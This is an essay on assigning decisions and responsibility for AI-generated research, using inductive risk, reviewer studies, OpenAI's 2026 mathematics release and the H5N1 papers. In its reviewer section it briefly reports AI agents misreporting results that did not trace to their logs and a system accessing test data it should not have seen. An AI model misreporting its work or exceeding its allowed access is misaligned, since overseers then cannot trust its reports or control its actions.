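In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because the evidence never makes it certain. How much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

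A simple rule shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the antibiotic is safe enough to use, F the loss from using it if it is not safe enough, and M the loss from holding it back if it is. The expected loss from using the drug is (1 − p) × F, and the expected loss from holding it back is p × M. Using it is better when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F/(F + M)

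The table applies the rule to two regulators who both accept the figure of 0.8.

| | Regulator 1 | Regulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F, loss from acting wrongly | 90 | 50 |
| M, loss from wrongly holding back | 10 | 50 |
| Threshold, F/(F + M) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from using the drug | 0.2 × 90 = 18 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Expected loss from holding it back | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |
| Decision | Hold back | Use |

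The regulators agree on every fact about the drug but make opposite decisions. A system that only estimates p, however accurately, can't determine which regulator is right.

Better predictions would still settle many disputes. If more data moved p to 0.95, both regulators would use the drug, and at 0.3 neither would. Their different values lead to different decisions only when p is between 0.5 and 0.9. The more often a system can give a confident and accurate answer, the less often anyone has to argue about F and M, and this is the strongest argument for relying on it.

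The rule also leaves out the possibility that the regulators could run another test before deciding. And adding up losses treats harm to one person as if a benefit to someone else could cancel it, which a patient who never agreed to the risk may reject.

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, a role for which an AI system seems well suited. However, Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, pointed out in 2000 that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error long before they have a final probability. In one of her examples, pathologists studying dioxin, a toxic pollutant, looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting all doubtful growths as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while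 leaving them out makes it easier to miss a real danger. An AI agent that sorts doubtful slides has to either count these growths or leave them out, so the 80% it reports may already reflect somebody's view of which mistake is worse.

### Who may set F and M?

A patient can often set F and M for herself. If no other drug can treat her infection, she may die without the antibiotic, so her M is high. Someone with a mild infection has much less to gain from it. But a patient can't set F and M for the people whom resistant bacteria may later infect, so a body with a mandate from the wider public must do that.

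Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would have institutions and affected communities decide the goals and uses of research, and researchers judge hypotheses and methods. They admit that the boundary is not sharp. In their example, the two groups may have to decide together how much evidence is enough when an error would have serious consequences.

A system could try to learn F and M from the people affected, by asking thousands of them or studying their choices, but it would then have to combine the results. Suppose half of them agree with Regulator 1 and half with Regulator 2. The average F is 70 and the average M is 30, so the threshold is 0.7, and the system would recommend the drug at 0.8 although half the people would refuse it. A rule that let those at most risk veto the drug would give a different answer. Someone has to choose between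 these methods, and that choice affects whose losses count.

Heidari and Mohseni grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could know our values perfectly, but argue that people form their values partly by deliberating with one another. A decision that skips this process therefore lacks something even if it is correct. Even a certain prediction of an election's result would not replace the vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly treats AI summaries of public opinion as aids to self-understanding and opposes making them binding.

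The election comparison is persuasive for large public choices but less so for the many scientific decisions that nobody deliberates about now, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate routine ones. They also accept that their view would delay or prevent some discoveries. This loss is smaller than it first appears, because they would let doctors use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands why, as doctors still do with lithium.

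### Letting a system decide within limits

Scientists have delegated decisions to computers for years. The ATLAS sky survey can detect a billion bright sources, and Stevance estimates in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it* that comparing one night's images by eye would take her a year. Software has to search the images, or astronomers would miss explosions that fade within days or weeks.

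Newer systems choose experiments too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, at an X-ray facility in New York State. AI agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where on the sample to measure next. One scientist set the aims and changed them along the way. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI, so neither the scientist nor any single agent could take sole credit for keeping the experiment on course.

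An institution can lend a system a narrow power to decide in this way. A laboratory might let an agent order any compound that costs under $500 and is not on a list of hazardous substances. A hospital could set F and M itself and let a system act whenever p is above the resulting threshold. Viehoff distinguishes an expert from the holder of an office, and the laboratory agent's authority would be of the second kind. Staff would have to respect its orders because the laboratory gave it this job, and if the laboratory installed a different agent, the power would pass to that one. The institution remains responsible for what it delegates. As *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) puts it, handing over operational control "does not transfer that responsibility".

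*How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* (2023) presents the stricter view that key scientific decisions should stay with human scientists. How much this limits AI systems depends on which decisions count as key. King's suggestion is more useful in practice. He would base a system's independence on its record, how uncertain its behaviour is, how bad an error would be and whether people could reverse it. Choosing where to point an X-ray beam and releasing a new microbe would then get very different treatment, even if the same system proposed both.

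Borrowed authority also has to be revocable in practice. Stevance imagines a researcher losing years of work because a company raises the price of its agent, withdraws a version or goes out of business. A laboratory may have the right to switch off its agent but be unable to manage without it because the staff have forgotten how to do the agent's job. People may also hesitate to overrule a system they regard as wiser than themselves. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* warns that their permission would then become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to withdraw it.

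### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many institutions try to keep control by having a person approve what the system produces. This helps only if the person notices when something is wrong.

In the clearest experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

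| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got more than half the images wrong after a bad suggestion, so expertise is not enough protection against wrong advice. The figures don't measure how many errors radiologists miss in hospitals, because the experimenters had invented the AI product and made it wrong unusually often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below its normal level, although correct advice helped them a great deal.

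Noticing a mistake does not always lead people to act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21% of the time) than when it was right (17%).

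Other studies are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a randomized trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have spotted its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance on automated systems varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

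A research paper is probably harder to check than a single image. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that the strength of a human check depends on which layer of the work the person can observe, and a tidy draft can hide a faulty analysis. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of papers that advanced agents wrote on open problems. Most of these papers reported results that did not trace to the agents' logs.

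AI systems can help with the checking. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into AI-produced research and asked people to find them. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also question an "audit agent" with access to the full record of the work. The second group's reports matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of the first group's. Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, and inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, the audit agents also uncovered a real problem when they found that the system had gained access to test data it should not have seen.

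Such help may become more necessary. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI systems on human approval makes their work look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. The paper accepts that many errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Someone who favours letting the system decide could use all this evidence. If reviewers mostly approve whatever they see, they add little but delay. That is a good reason to stop asking a tired person to approve each of a thousand outputs, but not a reason to let the system choose its own goals and limits. People can keep control of those and check a sample of the work with good tools. A regulator that has set F and M, and can suspend the system, has decided more than a reviewer who routinely approves individual outputs.

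### If the system had claims of its own

So far the system has had no stake in the outcome, but Resnik and colleagues leave open the possibility that later AI systems will become moral agents. A system might also have interests without being a moral agent. A mouse, for example, has no duties, but it can suffer, and laboratories have to take this into account.

If an AI system had interests, people should consider them in decisions that affect it. If deleting an agent or running it in a certain way harmed it, the laboratory would need a reason to do so, and someone should speak for the agent when people decide. Laboratory animals already receive similar protection. This protection would not give the agent a say in decisions about the antibiotic, just as it does not give the mice one.

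Moral agency would change more. A system that understood its duties and could answer for its work would meet the main objection to naming it as an author, and it might deserve praise for a discovery as a person does. Heidari and Mohseni observe that communities decide who counts as a member and who can be held responsible, and that they have changed these decisions before. If AI systems could take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their claims, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to refuse them either status. The wider community would then have to decide how to share control of research with them. *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* takes the opposite view, that AI should remain a tool "no matter how intelligent". It warns that an AI scientist might say it would rather study some other problem. The trouble this would cause is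 a reason not to build such a system, but it would not justify ignoring the system's claims once it exists.

A system with this standing could object to a use of its work, and perhaps refuse to help, as Rotblat did. A regulator could even appoint it to a committee. But finding the compound or predicting its effects well would not give it the right to decide whether patients take the antibiotic, since human chemists are moral agents and don't gain that right from such work either.

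Another problem with giving AI systems votes is that software is easy to copy. Anthropic's enzyme search alone ran hundreds of sessions of one model. If every copy of an agent could vote on the antibiotic, a developer could win by starting more copies.

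## How institutions take responsibility for AI-generated results

Organisations make most of the decisions about a drug like the antibiotic. When one of these decisions goes badly, people say the university or the regulator was at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be literally true or is only shorthand for blaming particular people who work there.

### Can an organisation be at fault?

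Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organisations are agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. Suppose a university committee must decide whether to send samples of the antibiotic to other laboratories. Its rules allow this only if the toxicity data are reliable and the laboratories can store the compound safely.

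| Member | Are the data reliable? | Is the storage safe? | Send the samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety officer | Yes | No | No |
| Toxicologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for sending the samples, yet a majority opposes sending them. If the committee adopted all three majority views, it would contradict itself. One way to avoid this is to vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows from them. The committee then sends the samples, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the compound poisons a technician, she won't get a proper explanation by asking each member for their view, because the safety officer and the toxicologist can truthfully say they opposed sending the samples. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question need not follow from its members'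 views on that question.

Pettit sets three conditions for holding such a group responsible. It must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge those options on the evidence, and have enough control to choose between them. A university that has an ethics board and can recall its samples seems to meet all three. Pettit also argues on practical grounds that if only individuals could be responsible, people could set up organisations that did harm and left nobody to blame.

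Sceptics think only individuals can be morally responsible. The British philosopher H. D. Lewis held in 1948 that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. Manuel Velasquez, an American business ethicist, argued that a corporation acts only through the bodies of its members, so the wrongdoers are the members who knowingly caused the harm. Punishing an organisation also hurts innocent people, such as students who may lose a library if a court fines their university.

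A sceptic could say that the committee's members chose their voting rule and knew it might produce results they disliked, so each is responsible for using it. This argument works well if they chose the rule, but less well if they inherited it from their predecessors.

Much of this dispute is about blame. A university can have legal duties to correct a faulty result and pay compensation whether or not it has a mind, and those duties remain when the researchers leave. A sceptic can accept these duties as a useful legal arrangement.

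List's view raises the question of whether an AI system, like a university, can be responsible without having feelings. In 2021, List tentatively accepted that some AI systems might one day qualify. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone else takes on the liability. For today's research agents, only having someone else take on the liability is realistic.

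### Many hands

In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

Suppose that in the antibiotic case, the agent's log contained a clear warning about toxicity. The doctoral student assumed that the software would display anything important. The senior researcher relied on the student, the journal's referees saw only the paper, and the licensing office relied on the journal. Several people could have found the warning, but each had some reason to think checking was someone else's job. This differs from a responsibility gap that arises because nobody could have known about an error.

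Thompson wanted to judge each person by what he or she did and could have known. He rejected both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone equally. The head of the university may have had no way of knowing about the log, and blaming everyone equally would treat a student who raised the alarm the same as a colleague who ignored her. In later work he added that some people should be responsible in advance for the design of the process, so that when it fails there is someone who ought to have fixed it. The organisation can be held responsible as well. The university could owe the technician compensation, while its research director answers for never having required anyone to read the logs.

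### What an organisation needs in order to answer

An organisation can announce that it takes full responsibility without anyone being able to make it do anything. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The party may then face consequences. For a scientific result, this suggests five requirements:

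- A named person makes the decision, so that the technician has someone to write to who can't refer her to another office.
- That person has the power to correct the paper or stop the work. Otherwise the organisation has only chosen someone to blame.
- The organisation publishes its reasons, which lets outsiders distinguish a considered risk from an oversight.
- People whom the organisation can't dismiss review what it did, and they can see the records.
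- Failure costs the organisation something, such as a grant, a fine or a retraction.

The requirements depend on one another. For example, reviewers who can see everything but can't impose consequences may write an excellent report that nobody acts on.

Different organisations are best placed to meet these requirements for different decisions. The table gives a sensible division for the antibiotic.

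| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the result | The user, then referees whom the journal chooses | The user can read the logs, and the referees gain nothing from a favourable answer |
| Announce it | The user and the university; the journal decides what it publishes | They will have to defend the claim |
| Correct it | The authors, or the journal if they refuse | The authors have the data, and the journal controls the published record |
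| License it | The university as owner, within the funder's conditions | Ownership gives it the power, and a funder can ask for public access in return for its money |
| Apply it | The regulator, then doctors and consenting patients | Patients bear the risk, and the regulator has a public mandate |
| Stop it | Any of them, each for its own part | A wrong pause is usually easier to reverse than an injury |

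The developer has few responsibilities in this table. It can switch off a faulty agent and should tell users about known faults. It doesn't decide whether the result is sound or how others use it, because it would profit from a favourable verdict and often knows less about the bacterium than the user does. This division assumes that the developer and the user are different organisations, but they were the same in OpenAI's mathematical work of autumn 2026.

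### The 722 manuscripts

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "across most areas of mathematics". The announcement did not include the proofs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained that they could not assess claims about problems the company had not identified.

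On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with its consequences, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model in an internal evaluation and published the results that it judged significant enough. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, is not a reliable measure of the model's success rate, because one family may settle several problems and the company may have left out correct answers that it judged insignificant.

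The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another manuscript claims that none of the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part greater than 7/8, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis, which says they all have real part 1/2. Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii”* reports that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a human who did this would immediately win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

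Most results came from one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The zeta result was an exception, and a person edited its text for readability. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and reproduce the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

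#### Checking and corrections

About 42% of the main results came with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that this check supports a proof's logic but doesn't show that the theorem is new or important. OpenAI warned that some of the remaining proofs might have problems, and described the collection as raw research data rather than polished papers.

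OpenAI made its first withdrawals within a day, removing three manuscripts and leaving 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI added a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

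The error was corrected much faster than most journals correct theirs, but accounts differ about who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both may have found it. If the audit did, OpenAI could have run it a few days earlier. Any outside experts who found the error were checking the company's work without pay.

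Checking the rest will take longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to read the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 719 manuscripts, one person would need more than 27 years to check them all. This estimate is crude, because many people can share the work and software has already checked part of it, but a computer needed only hours to produce each result.

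The writing makes this harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive and thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts, and said OpenAI should have first announced the results verified in Lean. That would have delayed more than half of the collection, but the delayed part was the one that most needed human checking.

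### When the developer judges its own work

OpenAI built the model, ran the tests, selected and announced the results, and controlled the repository. It also decides who may use the model. Thompson, who described the problem of many hands, later defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as the validity of research. By this influential definition, OpenAI has a conflict of interest even if everyone there is honest.

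In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a working group of mathematicians warned that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) also quotes Michael Harris of Columbia University, who thinks the laboratories are using mathematics to attract investment in a fight for survival.

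The conflict affects more than the wording of announcements, because someone who chooses the problems can make a model look better by choosing ones that suit it. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they suspected the model had thought of them rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. A model that picks its own questions may still produce valuable theorems, but its success rate would be weak evidence of how it would do on other people's questions.

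Other arrangements leave less room for doubt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempt in February at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge whose questions came from outside experts. OpenAI could choose how to present its answers but not which problems to count. A few days before the October release, Meta announced that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model to help write six papers solving five open problems. The mathematicians worked through an ordinary chat window and, as co-authors, could answer questions about the papers, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

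After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to explain exactly how they did so, including the prompts, training data and dates. Mathematicians have traditionally needed only the proof, because anyone with enough training can check it. Woit says the extra details would help settle disputes over priority, let others use the same methods, and help journals decide how to treat a theorem that someone obtained by typing "solve problem X".

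### Who set up the advisory group?

OpenAI's announcement of 21 September also introduced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies on how to deal with mathematics and mathematicians. They include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and Edward Witten. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite* both state that OpenAI formed the group.

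AGMAI gives a different account on its website. OpenAI approached some of the nine mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they decided to create an independent group instead and invited the others to join.

The approach followed a public dispute. On 11 September a group of leading mathematicians published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a letter protesting that companies rushed to announce solutions without leaving time for a proper write-up or citations. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 8,000 mathematicians eventually signed the letter.

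Members are unpaid. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else joins their conversations and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing limiting what they may say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical, legal and communications support.

That institute has its own link to the industry through the AI for Math Initiative, which Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm support. Rives's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* announced the institute as a partner, and Digital Watch's *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics* reports that the support includes funding. Imperial College London, where Hairer has a post, and the Simons Institute in Berkeley, where another member works, are also partners. Nothing suggests that this influenced AGMAI's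 advice. But Google competes with OpenAI, and a group that advises on conflicts of interest would do well to list such links beside its members' names.

A greater weakness is that AGMAI can only advise. Hairer accepts that companies may ignore the group or use its statements for publicity. He joined partly because refusing would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as enemies of technology. In reply, the mathematician Jérôme Buzzi doubted that the advice was needed, because a company that cared about academic standards could have hired people who knew them.

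Hairer's worry about publicity soon proved reasonable. Engadget described OpenAI's results as "confirmed" by the advisory group, AGMAI. But Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AGMAI had said its involvement did not validate the results, and had called the release a first step towards human understanding. Readers can easily mistake advice about how to publish a proof for a judgement that the proof is correct.

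### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did

AGMAI published its advice on 29 September, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. The members report that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. That may mean less than half, and people who answer such surveys tend to have strong opinions. AGMAI advises that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result should publish it in the usual way, through a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands the result yet, the company has further duties, which AGMAI lists in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

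The table compares these recommendations with the release a week later.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Published results from such a model and spoke of future releases | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published the manuscripts 15 days after announcing that it had solved more than 100 problems | Largely |
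| Cite related work and write readable papers | Published papers of uneven quality and promised better ones | Partly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with lasting identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for citation and revision, and kept earlier versions public | Partly |
| Don't use results as marketing | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "a new era of discovery" | Doubtful |
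| Name the model | Left it unnamed | No |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them with the results | No |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families | For a few |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computing | Partly |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state which ones remain | Formalised about 42% of the main results and warned about the rest | Partly |
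| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempts | Partly |
| Pay for work to help people understand the results, through outside non-profit bodies | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice and was looking for other places to host the papers. It deserves some credit, since it had only a week between the recommendations and the release, and most of the testing must have come earlier. But it could have published the prompts and the model's name in an afternoon.

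Engadget and IBTimes Australia both report that OpenAI did not release its prompts, yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a line telling the model that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Perhaps only part of a prompt became public. One line is not enough to show whether OpenAI's staff gave the model hints.

Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model could not solve. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of question it still fails on, and a student choosing a thesis topic would find that at least as useful as another proof.

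OpenAI followed the advice most closely on corrections and formal proofs, which help readers decide whether a theorem is true. It did worst on the records that would let outsiders judge its claims about the model. One would expect this from a company with a commercial interest in those claims, though a wish to hide its methods from competitors would have much the same effect.

### What other institutions have done

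Two days after the release, the US-based Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It regarded publishing over 700 files at once as a show of power rather than scholarship. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association has 752 members, who had already pledged not to work with commercial AI companies. The boycott will therefore affect OpenAI only if other mathematicians join it.

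Larger bodies have mostly issued principles. In June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which sixteen researchers had drafted over eight months. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the declaration criticises companies for announcing mathematical results through blog posts and press releases without the information needed to evaluate them. The declaration also asks individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI. The American Mathematical Society has a separate advisory group that considers AI's effects on research, publishing and teaching.

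By December 2026, no journal, university or major funder appears to have adopted a rule aimed specifically at mass releases like OpenAI's. Journals already have rules on AI authorship and disclosure, but these apply only to submitted papers. A company can publish on GitHub without an editor's approval, and if it pays for its own computing, funders have no grant to withdraw. Of the five requirements for an organisation that can answer for its results, OpenAI clearly had the power to correct them and used it promptly. But it lacked reviewers with access to all the records, and the only penalty it faced was damage to its reputation.

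Journals and universities could still have some influence later. If a paper builds on one of the unverified manuscripts, an editor could ask the authors to check that result first or state clearly that they are assuming it. A hiring committee could count the work of explaining or correcting an AI-generated proof as research. Otherwise, a young mathematician would be unwise to spend two months on somebody else's 80-page manuscript.

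### How much discretion should a developer have?

A defender of OpenAI can point out that the company built the model with its own money and had no general duty to publish anything. A company that had to satisfy a committee before every release might keep its results private, and mathematicians would be worse off. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that the day of the release began a new era in mathematics and mathematical physics. Even Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who worries about the consequences, called the results great for mathematics. Referees could have taken years to approve hundreds of papers, and in that time other people would have worked on problems that OpenAI knew were already solved.

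There are also reasons to keep some details private. A description of the model may help competitors. OpenAI said in September that new mathematics may have a wide range of applications, and that it was therefore thinking carefully about how to make the model's abilities more widely available.

The case against wide discretion is that the company gets the publicity while other people do much of the checking. Litt fears that funders will decide AI has "solved" mathematics and stop supporting the experts everyone relies on to understand the proofs. AGMAI also warned of a two-tier system in which companies with private models get ahead of everyone else. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed the group's remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

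Equal access to OpenAI's private models is a better demand than an end to testing them on hard problems. If OpenAI stopped, mathematicians would lose proofs that many of them want, and a competitor would probably continue similar tests. With access, mathematicians could choose the problems themselves and test the company's claims. But OpenAI would have to release a powerful model, and it may have good reasons to wait.

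Until then, a reasonable compromise would give developers wide discretion over what they build and test, but much less over how they support a public claim. If a company announces that its model solved a problem from one prompt, it should show someone the prompt. Most of the October results came from a single procedure, so this would take little effort. If OpenAI thinks the prompt or the list of failures is too valuable to publish, it could show both in confidence to reviewers it doesn't choose or pay, and let the reviewers report whether its account is accurate.

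## Who decides when a result is dangerous

OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day of publishing them, and the mistake did little harm. But if a paper describes how to make a disease spread faster, withdrawing it the next day achieves very little, because other people already have copies. Scientists call research dual-use when the same result could protect people or hurt them. Whoever releases such a result takes a risk on behalf of everyone else, usually without asking them.

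### The bird flu papers

By autumn 2011, two teams had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted its to *Nature*. Until then, nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. The papers were therefore a warning about a future pandemic, but they could also have helped someone start one.

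The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that someone could misuse. Selected scientists would still receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and both journals delayed publication. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government developed a suitable mechanism.

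The board changed its mind within months. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised both papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

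NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could improve flu monitoring in animals, and that withholding them might damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus and that somebody could soon misuse it. They doubted that health agencies could make much use of the findings in the near term, since monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

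The two sides disagreed about what the paper would enable someone to do, as well as how much risk was acceptable. Outsiders could not tell who was right because some of the evidence was secret. No known attack has used the papers since, but this only weakly supports the majority's view because biological attacks are rare regardless of what journals publish.

Each party controlled only part of what happened next.

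| Party | What it could decide |
|---|---|
| The authors | Whether to do the work, submit it and revise it |
| NSABB | What to recommend |
| NIH and the US health department | Whether to fund such work and whether to accept the board's advice |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Whether to publish |
| The Dutch government | Whether to let Fouchier send his manuscript abroad |
| WHO | Whom to invite to its meeting |

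Wren (2012) reports that Kathleen Sebelius, the US health secretary, accepted the board's new advice and that her department informed the journals. Fouchier still could not publish his paper, because the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop him from submitting the revised manuscript (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, 2012). The government soon gave him a licence, and both papers appeared by the end of June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds.

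#### Review came too late

By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the altered viruses already existed in two laboratories. The board could still influence who learned how to make them, but it was too late to decide whether they should be made. It said that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research rather than after it, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication". The US government released a new policy for reviewing this kind of work the day before the board announced its decision.

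Early review works well when a proposal says what the researchers are going to do. Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams, for example, knew they were trying to make a virus spread differently. But an AI agent may come across a danger that nobody proposed to look for. If the antibiotic team tells its agent to avoid toxic compounds, the agent has to estimate how toxic each candidate is, and its files may then contain a list of the most poisonous ones. A committee that read the proposal would have seen only a search for a medicine. The committee would need to decide when the agent must stop and who it must show its findings to.

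### Restricted data on AI-designed proteins

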